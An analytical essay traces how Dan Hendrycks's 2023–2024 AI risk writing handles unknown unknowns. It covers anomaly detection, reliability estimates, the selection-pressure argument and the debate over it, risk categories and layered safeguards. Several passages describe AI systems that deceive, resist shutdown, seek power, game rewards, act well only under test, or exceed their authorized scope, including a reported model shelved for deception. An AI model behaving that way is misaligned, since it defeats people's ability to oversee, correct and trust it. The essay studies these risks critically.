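# Unknown unknowns in Dan Hendrycks's writing on AI risk, 2023 to 2024

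## What unknown unknowns are, and how Hendrycks used the idea before 2023

An unknown unknown is a danger that people do not know they have missed. Such dangers are a persistent problem in safety planning. Engineers usually start by listing what could go wrong, then rank the entries and put a safeguard against each. However well they do this, the safeguards cover only the dangers somebody listed, and nobody can tell from the list how many it leaves out.

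Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a news briefing in February 2002. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), a paper from two German research institutes, opens with his remark that, besides the things people know they do not know, there are "the ones we don't know, we don't know."

Suppose a family moves into an old house. The stove is a hazard, a source of danger with the potential to cause harm, and the family understands it well enough. The wiring is a known unknown, a danger that people are aware of but do not fully understand, because the family knows it is old but cannot see its condition. A cracked flue is also leaking carbon monoxide, an odorless gas that nobody in the house has heard of. The leak is an unknown unknown, so the family sees no reason to buy a gas alarm. A heating engineer would have found the leak in minutes, so whether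 a danger counts as unknown depends on whose knowledge is being considered.

A flood that reaches the same house once in two centuries is a tail event, meaning a rare event with a very large impact. If most people in the town did not foresee the flood, it is also a black swan. A threat model is a specific account of who or what could cause a harm, and how, such as a burglar who comes in through the kitchen window. Nobody has a threat model for an unknown unknown.

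Most safety tests for AI systems cover risks that are already well understood. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues sorted 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for harmful behavior, by whether people are aware of the risk and whether they understand it. They put 170 under well-understood risks, 33 under known unknowns and 2 under unknown unknowns. The remaining five test for problems that specialists have documented but that safety testers tend to overlook. The two benchmarks for unknown unknowns are both open-ended. In one, language models wrote the test questions; in the other, researchers watched what developed as several AI agents interacted. Part of this imbalance is inherent to benchmarks, because a fixed test can hardly target something nobody has thought of, and any behavior that an open-ended test finds is no longer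 an unknown unknown. It is much easier for a benchmark to spell out its own blind spots, but only 72 of the 210 do so.

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit "focused on reducing societal-scale risks from ..." (Center for AI Safety, 2026). He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the World Economic Forum's profile, *Dan Hendrycks*, he contributed the main baseline method for detecting when a model's input is unlike the data it learned from. In 2023 he also became safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, for a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a biography from a Singapore conference on AI.

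Hendrycks's best-known writings on catastrophic risk are a paper on natural selection among AI systems (March 2023), an overview of catastrophic AI risks (June 2023), and the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024, though the print edition is dated 2025). He had already written about unknown unknowns before any of these came out.

### Brittle systems and the search for anomalies

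In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) set out a research agenda for machine learning (ML), the technique of training computer systems on data instead of writing out their rules by hand. They argue that such systems are often brittle in the face of unknown unknowns. For example, recognizing stop signs is one of the simpler things a self-driving car has to learn, yet the signs can be tilted, half hidden or displayed on LED panels, and the car should sometimes ignore them, as when one appears on a shirt or a traffic officer holds one upside down. Developers with petabytes of driving data had still not made their models robust to rare situations on the road. Each unusual stop sign becomes a known problem once somebody has recorded it, but the list of such cases does not seem to end.

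A larger example is the Flash Crash of 2010. Automated trading programs overreacted to unusual market conditions, set off a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

As one remedy, Hendrycks and colleagues propose robustness to black swans, the ability to keep working under conditions far outside past experience. They ask researchers to build test environments full of extreme and novel events, including simulated ones with the same structure as real tail events, and to find out where each system breaks. They also want models to keep adapting after training, because nobody can anticipate everything, though they acknowledge that this lets an adversary feed the models poisoned data. They want models to handle tail events better than humans do, and they cite the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 as evidence that groups of people handle such events badly too.

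The other remedy is anomaly detection, which flags inputs or behavior unlike anything seen before. A detector works from a model of what is normal. In a simple version that Hendrycks helped introduce, a program checks the probability that an image classifier assigns to its top label. If a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs gives "cat" a probability of 55%, the picture may well show neither, so the program flags it. The method applies to unknown unknowns because nobody has to describe the strange picture in advance. After a flag, the system can switch to a cautious fallback and pass the case to a human operator. Hendrycks and colleagues expect anomaly detection to help against deliberate misuse too, since defenders block familiar tricks most easily, which gives attackers a reason to try new ones.

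The technique was still weak in 2021, when detectors for large-scale images could not reliably flag plain random noise. False alarms are another problem, because operators who get too many of them stop paying attention, which is known as alarm fatigue. Testing is also limited in principle, because researchers can measure a detector only against anomalies they have chosen themselves and kept out of the training data. A good score is evidence that the detector can handle the kinds of anomalies they thought of, but extending that to other kinds requires a further assumption. Detectors also don't help against dangers that look normal.

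In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues sort hazards into five abstract kinds: known unknowns, unknown unknowns, emergence, long tails, and adversaries and deception. They note that the list is not exhaustive. They also mark which kinds of hazard each of their twelve research problems would help with. Eight are marked for unknown unknowns, including anomaly detection, the search for hidden abilities in models, and tools that help leaders make decisions. The other four, including defense against adversarial attacks, are not. The marks are based on expert judgment rather than measurement, but they show how widely Hendrycks and colleagues thought the problem spread.

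The kinds overlap, and a hazard can move from one to another. The stock market crash of 1987 was, in their account, a known unknown to a prescient few and an unknown unknown to almost everybody else. Something new that emerges in an AI system starts as an unknown unknown and can become a known unknown once somebody detects it. In a harmless example they give, users found after the release of one image-and-text model that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request made the pictures markedly better. This is still a bad sign, because users could discover a dangerous ability after release in the same way.

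### Eight hazards, and a warning about lists

The 2021 agenda contains little about existential risk, or risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Hendrycks later explained that he and his coauthors wrote it for an academic audience, much of which would not have been receptive to a full discussion of that subject. So the different tone of his next paper doesn't necessarily mean that his views had changed.

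Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, took up existential risk openly and listed eight "speculative hazards and failure modes", a failure mode being a particular way in which a system might fail:

- weaponization, the use of AI for destructive ends;
- enfeeblement, in which people hand so much over to machines that they lose the ability to govern themselves;
- eroded epistemics, a decline in people's ability to reason together under a flood of misinformation and persuasive AI output;
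- proxy misspecification, in which a system pursues a measurable stand-in for what people value and damages the real thing;
- value lock-in, in which the values of one powerful group become permanent;
- emergent functionality, meaning abilities or goals that the designers did not anticipate;
- deception;
- power-seeking behavior.

In the same paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against relying on this sort of inventory, because analysis that looks only at failure modes has "well-known blind spots". Older methods assume that a root cause sets off a chain of events that ends in an accident, so the analyst works backward from the accident. Feedback loops, multiple causes and self-reinforcing processes do not fit that assumption. A field that requires every piece of safety work to block a particular failure directly will also undervalue work that acts indirectly. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore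 identify a second group of influences, which they call diffuse factors. They put the most stress on safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that determine how seriously an organization takes safety. Others are the cost of safety features, the safety team's resources, the pressure to ship products and the quality of leaders' judgment.

Strictly speaking, this argument is about causes, and a danger with tangled causes may be well known. But it can be extended to unknown unknowns, because an engineer in a good safety culture who sees an odd result will report it and be listened to, even if no one can identify the cause. A safeguard against one failure mode doesn't help people catch problems they haven't identified.

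Both ways of thinking also appear in a questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika offer to researchers. They ask which hazards or failure modes a piece of work directly reduces, and their suggested answers include "unknown unknowns". They next ask about diffuse factors, and then for a future scenario in which the work could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life or, failing that, do a great deal of good. To describe such a scenario, a researcher whose work guards against unknown dangers has to name a specific danger.

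Anomaly detection is their running example throughout, and they now describe it outright as a way to detect unknown unknowns. They hope for a "watchdog" that spots rogue AI agents with time to spare, and for detectors that continually scan hospitals for new biological hazards. Yet when they match research areas to the eight hazards, they credit anomaly detection with help against four: weaponization, proxy misspecification, emergent functionality and deception. Enfeeblement, eroded epistemics and value lock-in are missing, which makes sense. These could creep up so slowly that each month looks much like the last, and a detector that compares the present with the recent past would have nothing to flag. (Power-seeking is missing as well, although elsewhere in the paper the authors mention it among the new goals that a detector might catch.)

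Their equation for risk gives another view of what a general safeguard can do:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

The multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact. Driving slowly reduces the hazard of a car crash, choosing safer roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seat belt reduces vulnerability. An analyst applies the equation to one hazard at a time and weights the results by each hazard's probability. For an unknown unknown, nobody can fill in the first term or the weight. The ability to cope is more promising, since a hospital with spare beds will do better in an epidemic of a disease no doctor has yet described. But this works only up to a point, and Hendrycks and Mazeika note that if people lose control of a strong AI system, their ability to cope may be zero.

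### Nines of reliability

Since no list is complete, no system is perfectly safe, and Hendrycks and Mazeika put this in terms of "nines of reliability". A system that succeeds with probability p has k nines, where

k = −log10(1 − p)

The chance of failure is 1 − p. At p = 90% it is 0.1, so k = 1. At p = 99.99% it is 0.0001, so k = 4. Each additional nine makes failure ten times less likely, but no finite number of nines amounts to certainty. They give four reasons why real systems cannot reach zero risk: adversaries, long tails, emergence and unknown unknowns.

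With most technologies, people reasonably accept the remaining risk once reliability is high enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risk is different because a single failure is permanent, so the nines of reliability should keep increasing. They support this with a model, which they admit is simplistic, where catastrophe strikes at a constant average rate. Civilization lasts about 100 years on average if the chance is 1% per year, and about 1,000 years if it is 0.1%. Each added nine multiplies the expected lifetime by ten, so the benefit does not diminish. However, each nine might well take more resources than the last, which the model leaves out.

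Estimating p is harder. If a system has run 10,000 times without failing, standard statistics gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, or roughly three and a half nines. This holds only if future runs resemble past ones, and an unknown unknown could make them differ. A calculated k is therefore best read as the system's reliability under conditions it has already met. Its true reliability may be lower by an unknown amount.

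### From root causes to contributing factors

Hendrycks developed the argument about causes at more length in Pragmatic AI Safety, a 2022 series of online essays written with Thomas Woodside, then an undergraduate at Yale. One essay covers complex systems, which have many interacting parts and overall behavior that cannot be worked out from the parts alone. Hendrycks and Woodside's examples include financial markets, power grids, deep learning models, the organizations that build AI and the research community around those organizations. They argue that searching for one root cause of an accident in such a system is unproductive, and that an analyst does better to ask which factors contributed to it and how to improve them.

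Their examples come from medicine and public policy. Smoking does not guarantee cancer, and a doctor often cannot say that a given patient's cancer came from smoking, but avoiding cigarettes is still a good way to avoid cancer. Far fewer children die in richer countries, though nobody can credit one child's survival to national wealth. By the same reasoning, a better safety culture could lower the risk from AI even if no one can point to the catastrophe it prevented.

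The analogy has a gap, as Hendrycks and Woodside partly concede. Researchers established the link between smoking and cancer from statistics on a great many cases. There are no such cases for existential risk, because no one would be left to study the first catastrophe. Hendrycks and Woodside rely instead on factors that have proved useful in other hazardous industries, so their argument depends on whether those lessons transfer to AI. Aviation and chemical engineers learned much of what they know from accidents that the rest of the world survived. AI researchers could learn some of the same lessons from near misses and small failures, provided that the fatal failure resembles the small ones.

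They also recommend that the field spread its effort over many lines of research, as an investor spreads money over many assets. The field has reasons to diversify, but they differ from an investor's. Each added researcher contributes less as a line of research gets crowded, and estimates of which line is best deserve little trust when the worst danger may be one that nobody has identified. Investors diversify to reduce the swings in their returns, and will accept a lower average return in exchange. Someone who wants only to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible has no reason to make that trade, and should send the next researcher wherever that person reduces the risk most.

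Jacob Steinhardt, who supervised Hendrycks's doctorate, wrote in *Complex systems are hard to control* (2023) that his own thinking owed a good deal to Hendrycks, who was an early proponent of the complex systems view while still a student.

By the end of 2022, Hendrycks had a list of dangers and a set of general measures for dangers not on the list, but he did not yet have a way to choose among those measures. Nobody can test a safeguard against a danger that no one has thought of, and almost any sensible-sounding habit can pass for protection against unknown dangers. His later works still had to address what, if anything, people can work out in advance about a danger for which they have no threat model.

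## Predicting AI behavior from selection pressure when the design is unknown

The design of the AI systems of the coming decades is a known unknown. They might be better chatbots, patchworks of existing methods or something entirely new. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that people who understand the competition among these systems can still predict some of the traits that will spread. He compares this to how astronomers predicted eclipses without fully understanding gravity, and how biologists worked out evolution long before they knew about DNA.

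### From three conditions to selfish AI

Evolution by natural selection requires three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970:

- variation: individuals differ in their traits;
- retention: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones;
- differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

Nothing in the list is specific to living things, and one of Hendrycks's examples is web browsers. Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built Internet Explorer's replacement, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

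Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three conditions for natural selection. There will be many different agents, because armies, companies and private users want different things. Developers will adapt new agents from old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse architectures and datasets. Users will adopt some agents more than others, and competitors will imitate the popular ones. The only remaining question is how strong the selection pressure will be, and Hendrycks thinks it will be strong if AIs adapt quickly, vary a lot, or face intense economic or international competition.

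Hendrycks looks for traits that would help almost any AI spread, much as eyes were useful enough to evolve separately in different branches of life. These include being useful and appearing useful. Trainers reward the answers they believe to be true, so they sometimes reward a false answer that matches their own mistake. Self-preservation also helps, since an owner is more likely to switch off an agent that is easy to remove than one the whole office depends on. Power-seeking can help too, because an agent with more resources does its owner's work better. He also expects selection to favor agents with weaker constraints, because an agent that only avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it.

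Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it spreads the AI's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. His examples include an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless. By that standard, much ordinary machinery is selfish, so the forecast of selfish AI is partly true by definition. The more alarming forecast, that agents will deceive people and resist shutdown, needs separate support. Hendrycks notes in an appendix that power-seeking and self-preservation can reduce fitness.

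Evolution has also produced a lot of cooperation. Vampire bats, for instance, share blood with members of their group that failed to feed. Hendrycks goes through the main mechanisms and argues that they would leave humans out:

- Reciprocity pays only while the other party has something to offer, and people rarely trade favors with ravens.
- Kin selection favors help to relatives when the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost. AIs would be far more closely related to one another than to humans. (The paper states this inequality the wrong way round, but the conclusion survives.)
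- Group selection rewards groups whose members help each other, but a group of AIs would keep humans only if they added something. It also encourages hostility to outsiders, as between troops of chimpanzees.
- Moral reasoning would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs choose to act on them.

The first of these arguments depends heavily on timing. People have a great deal to offer an AI while they own the computers and decide which models to run. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity might work with AIs about as capable as humans, but he is pessimistic about what happens later.

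### The Price equation, with an example

To show that Darwinian reasoning extends beyond biology, Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. He does not write it out. Its usual form is

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z measures some trait of an individual, w is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar means an average over the population. Δz̄ is the change in the average trait over one generation. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term is the average change in the trait between an individual and its copies, weighted by the number of copies. This term is zero if copying is exact.

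The following example is purely illustrative and is not Hendrycks's. Suppose 10% of the AI agents in use are loosely constrained, meaning that they will break a rule when it suits the task. Give these agents z = 1 and all others z = 0. Developers make 1.2 copies of each loosely constrained agent for every copy of each other agent, and the copies are exact. Then

w̄ = 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.02

Cov(w, z) = 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.2 − 1) = 0.018

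Δz̄ = 0.018 / 1.02 ≈ 0.018

The loosely constrained share therefore rises from 10% to 11.8% in one generation. If the rates stay the same, it reaches about 81% after twenty. But if oversight cuts the copying rate from 1.2 to 0.9, the share shrinks to 9.1% after one generation and to about 1.3% after twenty.

Developers could also change the last term of the equation by retraining some copies. With the rate still at 1.2 and the share at 10%, they would have to fix 15% of the loosely constrained copies in that generation to keep the share from growing. This assumes they can tell which copies need fixing.

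Lewontin's conditions hold whether the copying rate is 1.2 or 0.9. The Price equation also holds in both cases because it is an accounting identity. Together they establish that the population will change, but not in which direction, which depends on the copying rates and on who or what sets them.

### The breeding objection

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that humans set the rates at which AI variants propagate, as breeders do with animals. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing and reproducing in the wild. Dog breeders have selected many breeds for meekness and obedience, often by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from reproducing. Such breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions but produces the opposite of selfishness.

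Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad one, which includes breeding, to show that AI will evolve, and then draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection, where nobody is choosing. The accusation seems logically right, since the illustrative population above evolves in either direction. They do not claim that bred AI is safe, since people have bred fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AIs "go feral" and reproduce without human control, selection could well make them selfish and dangerous.

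Hendrycks anticipated the objection that developers can breed AI agents for the traits they want, and he answers that competition limits their choices. Companies usually select the models that keep them competitive, so he regards nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection carried out by people. If one developer breeds selfishness out of its agents, they may become less competitive, and another developer can sell selfish ones. After release, it may be too late to select, because people may come to depend on AI agents as they depend on the internet, which they cannot shut down and redesign to be secure.

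Hendrycks also doubts that people selecting AIs can see which traits they are selecting. Societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people restrain themselves when they might get caught. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to run cleanly during emissions tests and pollute afterward. An AI that recognized a test could similarly behave well during the test and badly afterward.

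Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is close to circular, because an AI that hides selfish motives must already have them. Their reply works well against the story of a scheming AI, but less well against the claim about appearing useful. A model with no hidden motives can still learn to tell people what they want to hear, because trainers reward it for doing so. But sycophancy is a much smaller danger than a takeover, and Hendrycks needs a further argument to infer the risk of a takeover from sycophancy.

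Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies and countries competed. Airlines feared for their reputations, and regulators set strict standards. Hendrycks also notes that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years, but he credits regulation and adds that regulators wrote the rules after fatal accidents. His own historical evidence is the move from Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program whose rules people could inspect, to deep learning systems that even their makers do not fully understand. Developers accepted the loss of transparency because the new systems performed better. This is good evidence that competition can reduce people's control, although opaque systems are not necessarily selfish.

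The debate continued in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. They see current techniques moving gradually toward ecosystem scenarios. In passages quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they object that farmers select animals for traits like the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control a cow. AI developers, they say, select for cognitive ability, and humans can control animals because they have more of it.

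Boudry answers that decades of selection for playing strength have not made chess programs harder to control. But he and Friederich say in their own paper that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world, and they expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that have one. Müller and colleagues also note that anyone can copy and modify an openly released model, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry points out that dogs and crops had no single breeder either, and that breeders with varied tastes selected for different traits. His answer works well for traits that only some users want, but appearing useful is different because it helps an AI with nearly every user.

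In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. There is little disagreement about AIs that reproduce on their own, since Boudry also thinks governments should probably ban them.

### Does competition erode safety?

Hendrycks's answer to the breeding objection depends on the claim that competition weakens human control. The claim also matters to his later *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which places evolutionary pressure within its AI race category. Leading AI companies made two relevant decisions in 2026; one is evidence for the claim and the other is evidence against it.

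Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as an attempt to deal with risks that did not yet exist when the company wrote it, which is why the company left the safeguards for its highest levels largely undefined.

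In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It said that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). This closely resembles Hendrycks's argument that careless developers outcompete careful ones. An Anthropic executive also said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

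Anthropic gave reasons besides competition for dropping its promise to pause. It says it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and finished after more powerful models had come out. It also says that governments had been slow to act and that one company alone might be unable to put some of the planned safeguards in place. It now publishes nonbinding safety goals instead of the old commitments, along with regular risk reports, some of which outside experts must review. The decision is better evidence of how competition affects commitments than of how it affects AI systems, because a company can drop a promise to pause without ever releasing a dangerous model.

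In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, it was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope and at reporting its actions (Kanchwala 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had paused some training for two weeks that summer after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and held back certain larger training runs until August 28.

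OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied and cheated looks like a breeder rejecting an animal that bites, and it counts against any strong claim that competition leaves companies no choice. OpenAI gave up a model that people expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But the loss was limited, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and still had a strong product to sell.

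Hendrycks could also find some support here. The unwanted traits appeared in a model meant to work more independently, and OpenAI rejected it for deception that its tests detected. A model that hid its deception better might have passed. Neither company's decision can show whether selfishness builds up over many generations of models, as a properly Darwinian account predicts.

### Dangers outside the model

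Reading Hendrycks's paper as an answer to unknown unknowns is an interpretation, since the terms "unknown unknown", "black swan" and "unforeseen" do not appear in it. The interpretation is reasonable because Hendrycks tries to say something about systems that nobody can yet describe. In the most closely related passages, he writes that ChatGPT's users quickly found ways around its restrictions that its creators "did not foresee", and that AIs that keep adapting after release could acquire unexpected behaviors once testing is over.

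The method narrows uncertainty about which traits a future agent will have. If Hendrycks is right, a safety team that knows nothing about the agent's design should still test whether it flatters its users, resists shutdown or collects more access than it needs. But the method does not prepare anyone for a danger outside its model, because an analyst has to choose the trait z before using the Price equation, and the result contains no information about traits nobody thought to measure.

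Hendrycks separately discusses dangers that do not come from the traits of any one agent. In his example, home buyers, banks and investors each pursue an ordinary goal and together cause a recession. Boudry and Friederich also accept that AI may bring risks "not on our radar yet", which regulators would struggle to identify in advance.

Hendrycks recommends combining several imperfect safeguards (the Swiss cheese model) and wants companies and countries to cooperate so that they compete less fiercely. Both could help even if his forecast is wrong and AI never becomes selfish. For example, a company under less competitive pressure has more time to investigate a test result that it cannot explain.

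## Four categories of risk, and organizations built to cope with surprise

Three months after the evolution paper, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which sorts dangers by their cause. It has four risk categories:

- **Malicious use** (intentional): people use AI to do harm on purpose. To show what is possible, the authors describe an experiment with a drug-design program that normally avoided toxic molecules. Researchers made it seek them out instead, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons.
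- **AI race** (environmental or structural): competition pushes companies or countries into risks that none of them wants. One firm automates whole departments, its rivals have to follow, and business ends up moving too fast for people to supervise. Evolutionary pressure belongs to this category.
- **Organizational risks** (accidental): researchers at OpenAI who were tidying some code accidentally flipped the sign of a reward. Overnight, a model that they were training to write uplifting text began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.
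- **Rogue AIs** (internal): an AI system pursues goals that conflict with people's interests. OpenAI trained an agent to score points in a boat-racing game, and it circled endlessly through three targets, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race.

Hendrycks and his coauthors cite Yampolskiy (2015) for this division. His *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* classifies AIs by whether they became dangerous on purpose, by mistake, because of their environment or independently. Hendrycks and his coauthors keep the four causes but change what goes under two of them. Yampolskiy's environment class is for leftover cases, such as an AI decoded from an alien radio signal or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in a computer's memory, and does not include competition. He also treats an AI with badly designed goals as a mistake, whereas in the overview it counts as rogue.

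*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, also started from Yampolskiy's scheme, partly because the scheme was simple and often cited. Any agreement between the database and the overview is therefore weak evidence that these are the right causes.

### What a category can hold

The malicious use category requires only that somebody means harm, so it includes attacks that nobody has imagined. A threat model is narrower, and one for a biological attack would specify an attacker, a pathogen and a way to spread it. Hendrycks and his coauthors acknowledge attacks nobody has foreseen when they write that their examples of malicious use are "only those we can foresee". They add that AI could help people create dangerous technology that no one can imagine today.

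This breadth is useful when a remedy acts on the cause. Restricting access to the most dangerous models means fewer people can carry out AI-assisted attacks of any kind, including unforeseen ones. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, by contrast, helps only against biological attacks.

But the categories don't include warning signs, so an official who knows that somebody will misuse AI still doesn't know what to look for. The four categories may also be incomplete, since the overview replaced Yampolskiy's catch-all class with one for competition. Suppose that AI companions work exactly as intended and are so agreeable that people gradually lose the ability to get along with one another. The overview has a similar story, driven by competition. The same thing could happen with a single provider and no race, and then it would fit none of the categories well.

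A catastrophe can also have causes in more than one category. In one of the paper's examples, a race to develop AI leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and a criminal uses it. A safeguard against any of these three causes might have prevented the harm.

### Accidents that nobody can rule out

The organizational category has the most to offer against unknown unknowns. Hendrycks and his coauthors begin it by arguing that disasters happen even without malice or competition. The space race had largely faded by the time the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, which killed at least 66 people. Challenger is the less clear-cut example, because they also say that NASA put the pace of launches ahead of safety, which suggests that an organization can put pressure on itself.

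They rely on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. Hendrycks explains in the textbook that such systems are complex, with too many interactions for anyone to foresee every failure, and tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a yellow maintenance tag covered the lights that showed the position of certain valves, and the operators did not notice that a critical valve was closed. Someone listing the plant's hazards in advance would probably not have thought to include the tag.

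An accident can happen even when no part breaks. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, so that the software could turn off the thrusters. When the legs unfolded during the descent in 1999, the sensors registered a landing, so the software turned off the thrusters and the spacecraft crashed. Every part worked as designed, so testing the parts one by one would not have revealed the problem.

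Flaws can also take years to appear. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was far better than most human players, but researchers discovered a weakness that let amateurs who knew about it win consistently. New abilities can also emerge without warning as developers train larger models. Hendrycks and his coauthors conclude that organizations should try to prevent accidents and make sure that any they fail to prevent do not become catastrophes.

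Safety culture is central to this. In a strong one, people treat safety as a goal in its own right and can raise concerns without fear of punishment. The models to copy are high reliability organizations (HROs), which run hazardous systems for long periods with very few serious accidents. The usual examples are air traffic control, aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants. Hendrycks lists five habits of such organizations:

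- They study every mistake and near miss, and remember that failures may occur that nobody has predicted.
- They distrust simple explanations and hire people with varied backgrounds, who will come up with different ones.
- They monitor operations closely enough to notice early when something is wrong.
- They practice improvising solutions to problems they have never seen.
- They let anyone raise an alarm, whatever their rank, and leave decisions to the people with the relevant expertise.

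People can practice all five without knowing what the next danger will be. The overview's other recommendations vary more in this respect.

In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a few users and widens access as it fixes whatever goes wrong. The company can catch problems it didn't predict, but only if they appear among the early users. A danger that arises only when huge numbers of agents interact may not appear at that stage, and a staged release offers no protection from a model that does damage inside the company before it is released.

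A response plan can be general or specific. Deciding in advance who is in charge and who can shut the system down helps in any emergency, but detailed instructions for dealing with a stolen model help only if somebody steals one.

The demand for affirmative evidence is more ambitious. Hendrycks and his coauthors want developers to make a positive case that a system is safe before they start training it, including predictions of what it will be able to do. This puts the burden of proof on the company, so a company that doesn't know enough to make that case has a reason to wait. If it could proceed until somebody found a problem, a danger that nobody had thought of would never stop it. But a safety case can only cover dangers its writers have considered, and reviewers with the same blind spots might approve it.

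A fail-safe, which keeps a system safe when it fails, comes closer to avoiding this difficulty. Tension in an elevator's cables holds its brakes open, so if the cables lose tension for any reason, the brakes clamp shut. The designer had to anticipate a falling elevator, but not every possible cause. In the textbook, Hendrycks suggests an AI equivalent that stops a system from acting when its confidence in a decision drops too low. This would work only if the system's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong.

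### Can good management overcome complexity?

If Perrow is right, good habits cannot make a complex, tightly coupled system free of accidents. The researchers who developed the theory of high reliability organizations disagreed, and pointed to organizations that seemed to avoid accidents. Hendrycks reviews several objections to their theory in the textbook. Operators in the successful organizations usually have near-complete knowledge of their technology, which has changed little in decades. Safety is also part of their business, since passengers would avoid an airline that kept crashing. Some are less tightly coupled than they look. Air traffic controllers, for example, leave extra time between landings, so one late plane does not cause a collision.

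AI companies compare badly on all these points. They do not fully understand their models and often replace them, and extra safety work can delay a product. Hendrycks and his coauthors accept that the practices of high-reliability organizations are not a complete solution and that AI companies will have to go beyond them.

Hendrycks calls the dispute unsettled. Some HROs have had many near misses, which might mean that they were lucky or that their safeguards worked. For AI, though, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Perrow's theory does not specify how often accidents must happen, so good habits could make them much rarer even if he is right. And HROs can show only a very low accident rate, which would not be enough if the effects of a single accident could be permanent.

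Success can also weaken good habits. The textbook describes safety researcher Sidney Dekker's account of how organizations "drift into failure" through many small changes. Someone skips a check, nothing bad happens, and people conclude they never needed it. The rarer accidents are, the longer this can continue before anybody notices.

### Layers with the same blind spot

Defense in depth means layering different safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. In the Swiss cheese model, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident gets through only where the holes line up. The safeguards in the overview include safety culture, anomaly detection, information security, transparency and red teaming, in which people look for weaknesses by attacking the system.

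According to Hendrycks, it is often reasonable to assume that each new layer removes about 90% of the remaining risk. His three layers are training a model to refuse harmful requests, giving it an "artificial conscience", and having other AI systems watch it. If each layer misses 10% of dangers and the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

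If all three miss the same 10%, the second and third layers add nothing and 10% gets through.

Even a small blind spot shared by every layer lets many more dangers through. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer still misses 10% of dangers, but 1% of all dangers are missed by every layer. If the layers fail independently on the rest, about 1.1% of dangers get through, over ten times more than before. A fourth layer reduces this only to about 1.0%, and adding more layers with the same blind spot can't bring it below 1%.

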